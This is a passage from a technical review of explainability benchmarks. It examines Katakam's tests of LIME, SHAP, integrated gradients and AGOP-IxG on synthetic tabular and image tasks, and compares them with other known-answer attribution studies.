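The linear task has 15 weights, each with a random size between 0.5 and 2 and a random sign. The interaction task uses six features, leaving 14 noise features, and the other two tasks use five, leaving 15.

The network has four hidden layers of 256, 256, 128 and 64 ReLU units. It trains on 4,000 examples for 200 passes, and the methods explain its predictions for the other 1,000. Its test accuracy is 92.1% on the linear task, 85.1% on the sparse nonlinear task and 84.0% on the interaction task. Katakam repeats the experiment with four random seeds, each with new data and a new network, and does not tune any of the methods.

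Katakam computes the reference attributions from the class-score formulas, without the noise. On the linear task, a feature's reference score is its weight times its distance from the training mean. On the nonlinear tasks, Katakam estimates the slope of the class score by moving each feature up and down by 0.0001, then multiplies the slope by the feature's value. All scores, including the methods' own, are then converted to absolute values and rescaled to sum to 1, so a method isn't penalized for getting signs wrong.

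### The measures

Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation between the features' positions in the reference ranking and in the method's ranking. It is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 on average for a random ranking. Top-k precision is the share of the reference's top k features that are also in the method's top k, where k is the number of informative features (five or six). Noise mass is the share of the total attribution that falls on noise features, so lower is better.

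Katakam computes all three only for examples that the network classified correctly, about 840 to 920 per seed, because a network that gets an example wrong may not be using the features in the reference. The table gives the means over the four seeds, with standard deviations for the Spearman correlations. The last row for each task shows the results of ranking the features at random and giving all of them equal scores.

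| Task | Method | Spearman | Top-k precision | Noise mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | AGOP-IxG | 0.707 ± 0.027 | 0.895 | 0.066 |
| | LIME | 0.696 ± 0.041 | 0.915 | 0.172 |
| | SHAP | 0.642 ± 0.047 | 0.801 | 0.160 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.559 ± 0.061 | 0.685 | 0.245 |
| | Input-times-gradient | 0.521 ± 0.048 | 0.643 | 0.299 |
| | Chance | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Sparse nonlinear | AGOP-IxG | 0.516 ± 0.005 | 0.514 | 0.244 |
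| | SHAP | 0.511 ± 0.004 | 0.515 | 0.409 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.403 ± 0.008 | 0.441 | 0.453 |
| | Input-times-gradient | 0.400 ± 0.006 | 0.440 | 0.461 |
| | LIME | 0.358 ± 0.008 | 0.423 | 0.619 |
| | Chance | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Interaction | AGOP-IxG | 0.534 ± 0.004 | 0.521 | 0.402 |
| | SHAP | 0.466 ± 0.004 | 0.478 | 0.496 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.432 ± 0.003 | 0.463 | 0.526 |
| | Input-times-gradient | 0.431 ± 0.003 | 0.467 | 0.536 |
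| | LIME | 0.230 ± 0.010 | 0.367 | 0.629 |
| | Chance | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

LIME's Spearman correlation falls from 0.696 on the linear task to 0.358 on the sparse nonlinear task and 0.230 on the interaction task, while SHAP's falls from 0.642 to 0.511 and 0.466. LIME scores higher than SHAP on the linear task but only about half as high on the interaction task. On that task, LIME assigns 37% of its attribution to the six informative features, compared with the 30% they would get if all 20 features had equal scores. SHAP assigns them 50%, so half of its attribution still goes to features unrelated to the label.

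The differences between methods on the nonlinear tasks are far larger than the variation between seeds. The differences on the linear task are less certain, partly because each seed draws new weights. On that task, LIME leads SHAP by only about one standard deviation and differs from AGOP-IxG by even less.

### Why LIME beats the gradient methods on the linear task

All four methods would agree on a linear model, except that LIME doesn't multiply by the input. They disagree here because the network is not linear, even though the rule behind the labels is. If the features follow a normal distribution, the noise changes about one label in 20 on this task. No linear classifier can fit these noisy labels, but a flexible network can. Katakam reports 100% training accuracy when discussing the nonlinear tasks. The linear task's network has the same design and is just as overconfident, so it has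 probably fitted its noisy labels too.

The input-times-gradient result is direct evidence that the network has rough slopes. The method computes those slopes exactly, so a noise mass of 0.299 means that the network's output responds to the noise features near the test inputs. To that extent the high noise mass describes the network correctly, but the benchmark counts it as an error because the reference comes from the task rather than the network.

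Research on image classifiers supports the link between noisy labels and steep slopes. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) trained networks on images with increasing shares of shuffled labels. The steepest slope at the training points rose with that share as long as the network could still fit the labels. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found that when a network is only just large enough to fit its training data, its output is especially sensitive around wrongly labeled examples. Both papers also found that much larger networks fit wrong labels more smoothly. Katakam's network has about 112,500 parameters for 4,000 training examples, so it may be smoother than the first two findings suggest.

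LIME smooths out the roughness because, as shown earlier, its raw coefficients are average slopes over the neighborhood. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that with unlimited samples, a simplified LIME that samples around the input gives the same explanation as SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They also note that single gradients can fluctuate sharply at small scales. Averaging largely cancels these fluctuations but preserves the slope of a linear rule, which is the same everywhere.

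The ranking on the linear task fits this explanation. Input-times-gradient uses the slope at one point and has the lowest Spearman correlation. Integrated gradients averages 50 slopes along a line and does slightly better. Scores then rise from SHAP, which compares the input with 200 background rows, to LIME, which fits a line to 1,000 samples, to AGOP-IxG, which uses gradients from the whole training set.

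On the nonlinear tasks, the same averaging removes part of the signal, because the slopes of a product average close to zero over LIME's wide neighborhood. The interaction task's class 2 score consists only of products, so it has no constant slope for LIME to estimate. LIME does less badly on the sparse nonlinear task, which includes two terms with a clear average slope, x₄ and sin(x₀).

Katakam attributes the remaining test error on the nonlinear tasks to label noise and calls it irreducible, but the paper does not calculate how much error the noise causes. For normally distributed features, the noise changes roughly a tenth of the labels on the interaction task. A network that had learned the class scores perfectly would be about 90% accurate, but the actual accuracy was 84%. The networks therefore seem not to have fully learned the rules that generated their data.

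### How AGOP-IxG works

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) summarizes a model's slopes across its training data. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) found that it closely matches a pattern in the weights of trained networks and can show which inputs a network has learned to use. In a network that detected lipstick in photographs of faces, for example, it highlighted the eyes. Replacing the lips in the test photographs with one person's lips reduced accuracy by 3.66%, but doing the same with the eyes reduced it by 27.22%. On tabular data, *xRFM* (2025) uses the diagonal of the AGOP matrix to measure each feature's importance to the whole model.

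Katakam turns this summary into a filter for single explanations. For each of the n training examples, the method computes the gradient gᵢ of the predicted class's logit, which is a list of 20 slopes. It then averages their outer products:

M = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

M is a 20-by-20 table. Each diagonal entry is one feature's average squared slope, and each of the other entries is the average product of two features' slopes. The next step is to find the eigenvectors of M, which are the directions in which the gradients vary independently, and to discard any whose eigenvalue is below 1% of the largest. This leaves a reduced table, M_K, built from the K remaining directions. To explain an input x with gradient g and baseline x′, AGOP-IxG returns

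score of feature j = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × (gM_K)ⱼ

which is input-times-gradient with a filtered gradient.

Suppose a useful feature has slopes of 2 or −2 across the training data, a noise feature has slopes of 0.5 or −0.5, and the two vary independently. M then has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At an input where both features equal 1 and the slopes are 2 and 0.5, input-times-gradient gives the noise feature 20% of the attribution. After the filter, the scores are 2 × 4 = 8 and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so the noise feature's share falls to 1.5%.

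The filter also exaggerates differences between useful features. If their typical slopes are 3 and 1 instead, contributions of 3 and 1 become 27 and 1. AGOP-IxG therefore does not satisfy completeness, and the sizes of its scores are hard to interpret. The exaggeration does not hurt its results much on any of the three measures, and it improves its result on noise mass.

Katakam attributes the low noise mass to discarding directions. But in the one seed for which the paper reports K, AGOP-IxG kept two of 20 directions on the linear task, 12 on the sparse nonlinear task and 19 on the interaction task. Its clearest lead in Spearman correlation is on the interaction task, where it discarded only one direction, so most of the benefit there must come from the multiplication.

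Using the whole training set helps when the same features matter for most inputs. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, tested a simpler filter of this type on small images containing a hidden shape. When the shape was always in the same place, the filter's overlap with the correct pixels was 0.314, and that of integrated gradients was 0.218. When the shape moved and turned from image to image, the filter scored 0.233 and integrated gradients 0.540. In the tabular benchmark, the informative features always occupy the same columns, which suits AGOP-IxG. A bank's model might rely on a feature for only a few unusual applicants, and the filter would then suppress it for those applicants.

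### Ties in the reference ranking

Each class score in the nonlinear tasks uses only two to four features. The others all have a reference score of zero, so they tie, including informative features that belong to the other classes. A method that returns 20 different scores cannot match a ranking with so many ties. If t features tie at zero and tied features share their average position, the highest possible Spearman correlation for such a method is

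√(1 − (t³ − t) / (20³ − 20))

The table shows this ceiling, along with two related figures. Where a cell has two numbers, the result depends on the class.

| | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the class score | 5 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |
| Highest possible Spearman | 0.76 | 0.52 or 0.62 | 0.62 or 0.70 |
| Spearman if all informative features come first, in random order | 0.74 | 0.43 or 0.54 | 0.51 or 0.60 |
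| Top-k precision if the method finds every feature in the class score | 1 | 0.50 or 0.65 | 0.59 or 0.71 |

The last row assumes random tie-breaking. For class 0 of the sparse nonlinear task, for example, the reference's top five features are the two in the class score and three of the 18 tied ones, so even a perfect explanation would match those three only by chance.

SHAP's decline on the sparse nonlinear task is therefore smaller than it looks. Its score of 0.642 on the linear task is 84% of the ceiling, and its 0.511 on the sparse nonlinear task is 82% to 98%, depending on how common each class is. On the interaction task it reaches 67% to 75%. LIME falls from 91% of the ceiling on the linear task to 58% to 69% on the sparse nonlinear task and 33% to 37% on the interaction task, so the ties do not explain its decline.

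On the interaction task, LIME's Spearman correlation of 0.230 means that it ranks the features in the class score between seventh and eighth out of 20 on average. SHAP ranks them between fourth and fifth. A perfect ranking would give these features an average position of 2 or 2.5, and a random one would give them 10.5.

The linear column also shows that Spearman correlation depends little on the order of the informative features. Getting that order completely right raises the correlation only from 0.74 to 0.76. In this benchmark, the measure mostly tests whether a method separates the features in the class score from the rest, so it is weak evidence of whether a method would identify the main reason for a refused loan.

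### A reference that is itself input-times-gradient

On the nonlinear tasks, the reference attribution is input-times-gradient, applied to the class score instead of the network. This choice is questionable because the hand calculations showed that the methods can disagree about such functions even when they all work correctly. For sin(x₀) + x₁² at x₀ = 1.5 and x₁ = 0.5, the reference scores before rescaling are 0.11 for x₀ and 0.50 for x₁. The two terms contribute 1.00 and 0.25, and integrated gradients and SHAP with a zero baseline would return these same values.

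This flaw has little effect on the results. Reversing the order of these two features would lower a method's Spearman correlation by only 0.003, and noise mass does not use the reference scores if the noise features are the 14 or 15 unused columns. If the flaw favored any method, it should have been input-times-gradient, but SHAP beat it on every measure in both nonlinear tasks.

The paper's definition of noise mass is slightly ambiguous because it describes noise features, in brackets, as those with a true attribution of zero. Taken literally, this would include features that are informative only for other classes. Giving every feature an equal score would then put 85% to 90% of the attribution on noise in the sparse nonlinear task and 80% to 85% in the interaction task. LIME would be further from chance but still rank last.

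### Logits and the shared function

A more serious problem is that the labels do not determine the class scores. If we add 5x₇ to all three scores in the linear task, the largest score stays the largest, so every label stays the same. But x₇, a noise feature, would usually have the highest reference attribution. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) make the same point about networks in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding any function to all of a classifier's logits leaves its probabilities and training loss unchanged, but it can change the gradient of each logit arbitrarily.

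So even a network that had learned the task perfectly could have logits that differ from Katakam's class scores. It might have learned centered scores, each equal to the original score minus the average of all three. Training favors centered scores because the gradients of the loss with respect to the three logits sum to zero for each example. AGOP-IxG also kept only two directions on the linear task, which is weak evidence that the network learned centered scores. Three unrelated sets of weights would normally span three directions, but centered sets sum to zero and span only two. The evidence is weak because it comes from one seed and a third direction could have fallen below the cutoff.

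Centering hardly matters on the linear task, because all three class scores use the same five features. On the nonlinear tasks, it brings the other classes' features into each logit. A correct explanation of a centered class 0 logit on the sparse nonlinear task would therefore credit x₂, although the reference gives x₂ zero. An explanation that ranked all the informative features first, but in random order, would have a Spearman correlation of 0.43 or 0.54. SHAP's 0.511 and AGOP-IxG's 0.516 may therefore be about as high as a correct explanation can score, so the benchmark can't show which of the two is better on this task. LIME's 0.358 is well below that range, and its 0.230 on the interaction task is just over half of 0.43.

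### What LIME was explaining

The gradient methods explained the logit of the predicted class. SHAP's DeepExplainer presumably did too, since it explains whatever the network outputs. For LIME, the paper mentions only "predicted-class output", which probably means the predicted class's probability, since LIME explains probabilities by default.

The two outputs answer different questions. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated a study of this difference in image classifiers. For most gradient-based methods, explaining the probability of class t is equivalent, up to a common factor, to explaining

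logit of t − Σ αₛ × (logit of s)

where the sum runs over the other classes and αₛ is the share of the remaining probability that belongs to class s. Any function common to all the logits cancels. An explanation of the probability therefore shows why the network chose this class over its closest rivals, while an explanation of the logit shows what raised this class's own score. When Eriksson and colleagues changed pixels according to the first type of explanation, the class's probability and the network's accuracy rose. Changing them according to the second type mainly raised the logit.

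This mismatch makes the comparison unfair to LIME on the nonlinear tasks, where the rival classes use different features. But giving credit to features that are informative for the rival classes does not explain why LIME gives over 60% of its attribution to pure noise, if "noise mass" has its natural meaning. Saturated probabilities alone cannot explain the difference between tasks either, because the network was just as confident on the linear task, where LIME did well.

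The paper also omits LIME's limit on the number of features. According to the appendix, all settings were the software's defaults, although the 1,000 samples were not. If Katakam kept the default limit, LIME scored only ten features and gave the other ten zero. Those zeros tie, as most of the noise features do in the reference. Whenever all ten are noise features, the ties alone raise LIME's Spearman correlation by 7%. Without that increase, its 0.696 on the linear task would be about 0.65, almost the same as SHAP's 0.642. LIME's second place on the linear task may therefore be partly due to a default setting. The limit does not explain its last place on the nonlinear tasks, because it would usually have helped LIME there too.

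## Do other known-answer tests show the same pattern?

In Katakam's tabular tests, LIME did well on the linear task and worst on the two nonlinear ones. SHAP also does better than LIME in other known-answer tests when the model has nonlinear effects or feature interactions. However, LIME has no reliable lead on linear models in those tests, and integrated gradients' results on image tests range from first place to below chance. Several of these tests use an answer key that suits one method better than another, so their scores need some interpretation.

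### Linear models

The simplest test is to explain a linear model, since its coefficients determine the correct contributions once we choose a baseline. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) did this with 40 public tabular datasets in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* They trained linear regression on 20 of the datasets, and logistic regression and naive Bayes on the other 20. They tested LIME and KernelSHAP, each with 5,000 samples per explanation, and local permutation importance, which replaces one feature's value with values from other rows and records the average change in output.

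In the answer key, each feature's score is its coefficient times its value. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between this key and each method's scores, using absolute values. The two indented rows split the logistic regression datasets by column type.

| Model | Datasets | LIME | SHAP | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 20 | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 20 | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
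| – numeric columns only | 6 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| – some categorical columns | 14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Naive Bayes | 20 | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

The drop from linear to logistic regression looks strange, because the researchers passed the log odds, which are linear, to every method. They suggest in their conclusion that LIME and SHAP may fail because they explain probabilities, but that explanation contradicts this setup.

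The split by column type suggests a different cause. On datasets with only numeric columns, LIME does almost as well as on linear regression. SHAP's average is lower mainly because of two datasets, one with 58 features and one with three. On the other four, LIME averages 0.87 and SHAP 0.85. The collapse in scores comes from the datasets with categorical columns, and is probably due at least partly to the answer key.

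Rahnama and colleagues use one-hot encoding, which turns a category such as housing into one yes-or-no column for each possible value. The key gives zero to every column that is off, because any coefficient times zero is zero. SHAP and LIME compare the input with other inputs, for which the column may be on, so they give it a score. Suppose a model adds 3 points for homeowners, 2 for people with a mortgage and 1 for tenants, and the applicant is a tenant:

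| | Owner | Mortgage | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's value | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of all applicants | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Answer key | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP | −1.5 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| LIME, columns declared categorical | −3 | −2 | +1 |

Both explanations describe the model correctly by their own definitions. But the absolute values of SHAP's scores have a Spearman correlation of 0 with the key, and those of LIME's scores have a correlation of −0.87. In a dataset with many such columns, the average correlation for correct explanations could easily be close to zero.

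An experiment in the same paper partly supports this reading. In synthetic data with 40 features, converting more of the features into categories lowered the scores of all three methods on linear regression too. But the scores of LIME and SHAP fell only slightly on logistic regression, so the key may not account for the whole collapse.

Numeric features can cause the same conflict, because the key implies a baseline of zero while SHAP compares the input with the average. Standardizing the features removes the conflict by setting their averages to zero. When Rahnama and colleagues instead rescaled each feature by its minimum and maximum, LIME's average score on logistic regression fell from 0.258 to 0.165 and SHAP's rose from 0.212 to 0.239. SHAP therefore scored higher than LIME after the rescaling, although the models' accuracy hardly changed.

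Naive Bayes could have been a useful test of curved functions. It describes each feature within each class by a bell curve, so its log odds are a constant plus one term per feature,

ln [ density of xⱼ in class 1 / density of xⱼ in class 2 ]

which is a quadratic function of xⱼ. SHAP's scores are exact for such an additive model. But the key credits each feature with its entire term, including constants that could just as well belong to the intercept, while SHAP subtracts the term's average. The low correlation of 0.228 is therefore weak evidence against SHAP.

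The permutation column offers another check. On a linear model, the permutation score of feature j is

average of wⱼ(zⱼ − xⱼ) = −wⱼ(xⱼ − meanⱼ)

where z runs over the reference rows. This is SHAP's score with the sign reversed, so with the same reference rows, the two methods must agree exactly in absolute value. Yet on a red wine dataset, SHAP's correlation with the key was 0.881 and that of permutation importance was 0.143. On a dataset called Kin8Nh, permutation importance led by 0.997 to 0.920. Such gaps must come from the reference data or the software, and they are larger than the difference between LIME and SHAP on linear regression. The researchers' own significance test doesn't separate LIME from SHAP there, and it finds no significant differences at all for the two classifiers.

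The study also included a deletion test, which resets the highest-scoring features to a reference value and measures how far the prediction moves. On logistic regression, permutation importance moved the prediction furthest, by an average of 40.7, compared with 36.5 for LIME and 35.8 for SHAP. This ranking differs from the one based on the answer key, but that is unsurprising because permutation importance also works by replacing a feature and measuring the change.

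OpenXAI, a 2022 benchmark, is biased in a different way. According to Rahnama and colleagues, its answer key for logistic regression is the list of coefficients, which is the same for every input. SmoothGrad and other gradient methods matched this key better than LIME and SHAP did. But the gradient of the log odds is exactly that list, so gradient methods were almost certain to do well, whereas SHAP's contributions can correctly rank the features in a different order.

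None of these results reproduces LIME's lead over SHAP on Katakam's linear task. This may be because LIME smooths out abrupt changes in a model's slope, which Katakam's network has but linear and logistic regression do not.

### Additive models with curves and interactions

An answer key made of slopes can mislead even more on a curved model. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* that a feature can have a negative slope and still make a positive contribution. The later version of that work, *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023), uses the terms that the model adds up as its answer key.

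The researchers generated 2,000 random formulas from operations such as squares, logarithms, products and quotients. The formulas had between 2 and 1,024 features, of which up to 95% had no effect, and each interaction involved two or three features. They also trained models on data about house prices, reoffending, home loans and handwritten digits. They ran LIME with binning off and no limit on the number of features, then multiplied its slopes by the feature values to get contributions.

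#### Matching scores to terms

An interaction is a single term, but LIME and SHAP give separate scores to the features in it. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore compare sums. For

f = a² + bc

they compare a's score with a², and the sum of b's and c's scores with bc. This avoids the debatable question of how to divide a product between its factors. The cost is that the test cannot detect a bad division. Terms that share a feature form one group, so for ab + bc the test checks only the total of all three scores.

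SHAP with background data passes this test by construction. The Shapley values of a sum of functions are the sums of their Shapley values, and a feature gets nothing from a term that doesn't contain it. Completeness therefore holds for each group G separately:

sum of SHAP scores in G = f_G(x) − average of f_G

Carmichael and Scheirer then add the average of f_G back to SHAP's total, which gives f_G(x), the entry in the answer key.

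When the model has no interactions, KernelSHAP does not even suffer from sampling error. If the features in S keep their values and the rest take background values, the average output is a constant plus

Σ_{i in S} [ fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ ]

This is exactly linear in the yes-or-no variables that KernelSHAP uses, no matter how curved the fᵢ are. KernelSHAP's regression therefore recovers the right coefficients from any sufficiently varied sample of combinations.

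#### Results

The error measure is cosine distance, which treats two lists of contributions as vectors and compares their directions, ignoring their magnitudes. It is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. In the table, "splines" means a generalized additive model, which adds up smooth curves, and "networks" means a sum of small neural networks. Both kinds of model may include interaction terms.

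| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | Splines | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| | Networks | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| Reoffending | Splines | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| | Networks | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| Home loans | Splines | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| | Networks | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

SHAP's near-zero distances confirm that the software does what the theory predicts. Its largest error is on the digits. Each image has 120 pixels, so KernelSHAP can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible pixel combinations. The network also combines neighboring pixels, and these interactions make the result depend on which combinations KernelSHAP samples.

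LIME's errors are harder to interpret because only SHAP gets the average contribution added back. Suppose two terms contribute 11 and 9 to a prediction, and each averages 10 over the data. The correct contributions relative to the average are +1 and −1. Adding the averages back gives 11 and 9, so the cosine distance from the true contributions is 0. Without that step, the distance is 0.90, even though the explanation is correct. Adding the averages back can also hide errors. An explanation with both signs wrong, −1 and +1, would become 9 and 11, with a distance of only 0.02.

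The plots in Carmichael and Scheirer show that some explanations follow a feature's true curve but sit too high or too low. This offset may partly explain why LIME did so much worse on splines than on networks, though the splines may also have been more curved. Scoring alone doesn't explain LIME's failure on curves, because correcting the average can't turn its straight lines into parabolas.

The benchmark also included SHAPR, a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features, as the conditional option does. Its distances on the house-price models were 0.111 and 0.209, far above SHAP's 0.001. Carmichael and Scheirer found this surprising, but SHAPR's scores depend partly on correlations in the data, and the answer key reflects only the model.

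On the random formulas, every method's error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features per interaction. SHAP stayed closest to the known answers. Its definition guarantees the right total for every group, so its growing error must come from approximation, probably from sampling combinations and from reducing the background data to 100 representative points.

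LIME seemed to improve as the number of features increased, but only because it failed on the harder formulas. It produced explanations for 39% of the formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP. Carmichael and Scheirer attribute most such failures to altered copies of the input on which the formula could not be evaluated. The features were uniform between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Raw LIME samples from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, so about 8% of its values fall outside the original range, where a logarithm or a square root may be undefined. SHAP still performed better, even though leaving out the formulas on which LIME failed favors LIME somewhat in any comparison.

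XAI-Bench, a set of synthetic datasets from 2021, produced the same ranking with a different measure. Rahnama and colleagues report that SHAP was more faithful than LIME in XAI-Bench's removal-based tests, but that both methods became inaccurate when the data contained many uninformative features. Katakam's noise features caused similar problems for both methods.

### Shapes hidden in images

Images make it possible to test explanations with thousands of features, because the designer can choose which pixels carry the answer. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, hid T-shaped and L-shaped figures in noisy gray images of 64 × 64 pixels. A perfect explanation would highlight only the pixels that belong to the figures. The four tasks differ in how the figures determine the class:

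| Task | What distinguishes the two classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T at the top left or an L at the bottom right, added to the background |
| Multiplicative | The same figures in the same places, but multiplied into the background |
| Moved and rotated | A T or an L, at a random position and angle |
| Exclusive-or | Both figures in every image, with equal signs (both added or both subtracted) in one class and opposite signs in the other |

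Clark and colleagues trained a linear classifier for the first task and two kinds of neural network for all four. They compared sixteen attribution methods with four crude alternatives that ignore the model, including random scores and a Laplace filter, which detects edges. One of their measures is the share of total attribution that falls on the figures, which equals one minus the noise mass.

No method was best overall. Performance varied widely with the task, the network and the background. In the examples shown, LIME often failed to produce sensible explanations for any of the models, including the linear one, although it did well on Katakam's linear task. One likely reason is that a surrogate with one coefficient per pixel would have 4,096 to estimate, and even 20 can require many samples.

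The edge detector beat nearly all sixteen methods on backgrounds of smoothed noise, in both the moved-and-rotated task and the exclusive-or task. Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on unsmoothed noise, which Clark and colleagues attribute to suppressor variables, here background pixels that help the model cancel noise. Explanations for the same task could also differ greatly between two networks with similar accuracy, so part of the variation comes from the models.

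The tasks differ in how strongly the figure stands out as well as in their formulas, because the researchers adjusted this to make each task learnable. On plain noise, the figure had a weight of 0.03 in the linear task and 0.575 in the moved-and-rotated task. Explanations of the convolutional network did very well on moved figures, but those figures were also much easier to see, so the results do not isolate the effect of nonlinearity.

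The exclusive-or task is also easier for some methods than the version with zeros and ones. If s and t are the signs of the two figures, the class depends on their product st. With a blank image as the baseline, integrated gradients and SHAP would each give half of st to each figure, so in principle they can find both. In the version with zeros and ones, both methods gave 0 and 0 at (1, 1).

#### Integrated gradients on small images

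In the image study mentioned earlier, Katakam reran the four tasks on 8 × 8-pixel images, using a convolutional network with only 234 parameters. The study compares integrated gradients with other gradient methods but leaves out LIME, SHAP and input-times-gradient. Its main measure is overlap, the number of pixels in both the highlighted region and the figure divided by the number in at least one of them. The table gives the average overlap on backgrounds of uncorrelated noise.

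| Task | Random scores | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.059 | 0.201 | 0.181 | 0.218 |
| Multiplicative | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.165 | 0.048 |
| Moved and rotated | 0.061 | 0.225 | 0.242 | 0.540 |
| Exclusive-or | −0.008 | −0.038 | −0.025 | −0.142 |

On the multiplicative task, integrated gradients gave the figure 6.2% of the attribution, slightly less than the 6.3% it got from random scores. Katakam blames noisy gradients along the path and concludes that the method actively avoids the figure, but the difference is too small to support that conclusion.

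The baseline may explain integrated gradients' low overlap better than noise does. In Clark and colleagues' formula, the figure weakens the background, which pulls the figure's pixels toward zero. The baseline is also zero, so integrated gradients gives little credit to the pixels that carry the answer. The plain gradient needs no baseline and has almost twice the overlap. The best result, 0.337, came from averaging the squared slope over all training images. This produces the same map for every image, so it works only because the figures are always in the same place.

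When the figures move, integrated gradients has more than twice the overlap of any other method. Multiplying by the pixel value probably helps here, since the figure is much more prominent than the background. Clark and colleagues included the image itself among their crude alternatives, which helps check for this effect. Katakam compared the methods only with random scores, so we can't tell how much of the 0.540 comes from the brightness of the figure and how much from the network.

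The last row of the table, for exclusive-or, is not comparable with the other three. Its negative numbers cannot be overlaps in the stated sense, because a ratio of two pixel counts is never below zero. According to Katakam's caption, a negative value means more attribution on the background than on the figures, which suggests that the measure for this task is some kind of difference between the two. The random scores are consistent with this, since they average about 0 on this task, as expected for a difference, rather than the 0.06 or so that overlap gives on the other tasks.

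By another measure in the same study, integrated gradients did better on exclusive-or, though still poorly. The highest-scoring pixel lay on a figure in 20% of its explanations, compared with 5% for random scores. Katakam argues that every method based on first derivatives fails on exclusive-or because the slopes cancel on average. They do cancel over the whole dataset, since each figure's slope depends on the sign of the other. But in a single image that sign is fixed, so the slope need not be zero.

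Katakam also tested a larger network that classified computer-generated scenes by whether most of the objects were metal or rubber. Integrated gradients had an overlap of 0.109 with the objects, again below the 0.130 of random scores. SmoothGrad did best, with 0.179. Katakam emphasizes that a gradient filter based on the training data beat integrated gradients by 18% on these scenes, but the filter's overlap of 0.129 was also no better than random.

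### Changing only the formula

A cleaner test would keep the data fixed and change only the function. Meng, Sun and colleagues come close to this in *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection*, which uses simulated measurements of 26,000 genes. In each run, 20, 100 or 500 genes affect the outcome through one of seven kinds of relationship: linear, sine, logarithmic, power, exponential, a mixture of these, or an interaction. The methods tested include LIME, DeepLIFT and a gradient-based version of SHAP. A method's score is the share of the relevant genes that it ranks in its top 2%, so a random ranking would score 2%.

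This design tests whether a method finds the right features for a dataset as a whole, but it does not check the size or sign of the attributions in any single explanation. Meng and colleagues found LIME computationally infeasible on their simulated genetic variant data, which has 350,000 features, but they could run DeepLIFT and the gradient-based SHAP.

*XAI-Units* (2025) applies the software engineering practice of unit testing, in which each test checks one small piece of behavior against a known result. This suits attribution methods well because a failure on a simple product of inputs is much easier to diagnose than a low average score over many datasets.

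### Who wins where

The evidence is strongest for SHAP's advantage over LIME on additive curves, which both the mathematics and the experiments support. The evidence on interactions is weaker, because the largest test checks only the total for each group of interacting features. For integrated gradients, the position of the baseline seems to matter at least as much as whether the task is linear.

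| Known-answer test | Methods compared | Best result | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | LIME, SHAP | SHAP, narrowly | The difference is not significant |
| Logistic regression, numeric features | LIME, SHAP | LIME | Two of the six datasets account for most of its lead |
| Logistic regression, some categorical features | LIME, SHAP | Neither | The key gives zero to every category that is off |
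| Additive models trained on real data | LIME, SHAP | SHAP | Only SHAP gets the average contribution added back |
| Random formulas with interactions | LIME, SHAP | SHAP | LIME explained only 39% of the formulas |
| Large images, all four tasks | Sixteen methods | No consistent winner | The figures stand out more in some tasks than in others |
| Small images, linear | Gradient methods | Katakam's gradient filter | The figures never move, which suits the filter |
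| Small images, multiplicative | Gradient methods | One fixed map for all images | Integrated gradients uses a baseline that hides darkened pixels |
| Small images, moved and rotated | Gradient methods | Integrated gradients | The brightness of the figure may help |
| Small images, exclusive-or | Gradient methods | Unclear | The overlap score does not match its definition |

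## What counts as the right answer when the model is nonlinear?

Known-answer tests differ in what they treat as the answer. Carmichael and Scheirer used the terms of the model's own formula, whereas Katakam derived reference scores from the formulas that generated the labels. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, so asking which of two explanations is correct usually means asking which requirements one prefers. That choice is less arbitrary once the user has stated a question, such as whether a higher income would have changed a loan decision, because the explanation can then be judged by whether it helps answer that question.

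These standards can conflict even on a linear model with two features.

### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose that blood pressure is related to a disease and age is not, but blood pressure also rises with age. A model receives two features:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

Here x₁ is how far a patient's blood pressure is above average, s is the part related to the disease, and d is the part due to age. The second feature, x₂, is also d, but calculated from the patient's date of birth. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which equals s. So x₂ is a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to what the model predicts but improves the prediction by canceling noise in another feature. The medical example comes from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), and the equations come from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye,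 Haufe and Hansen, 2025).

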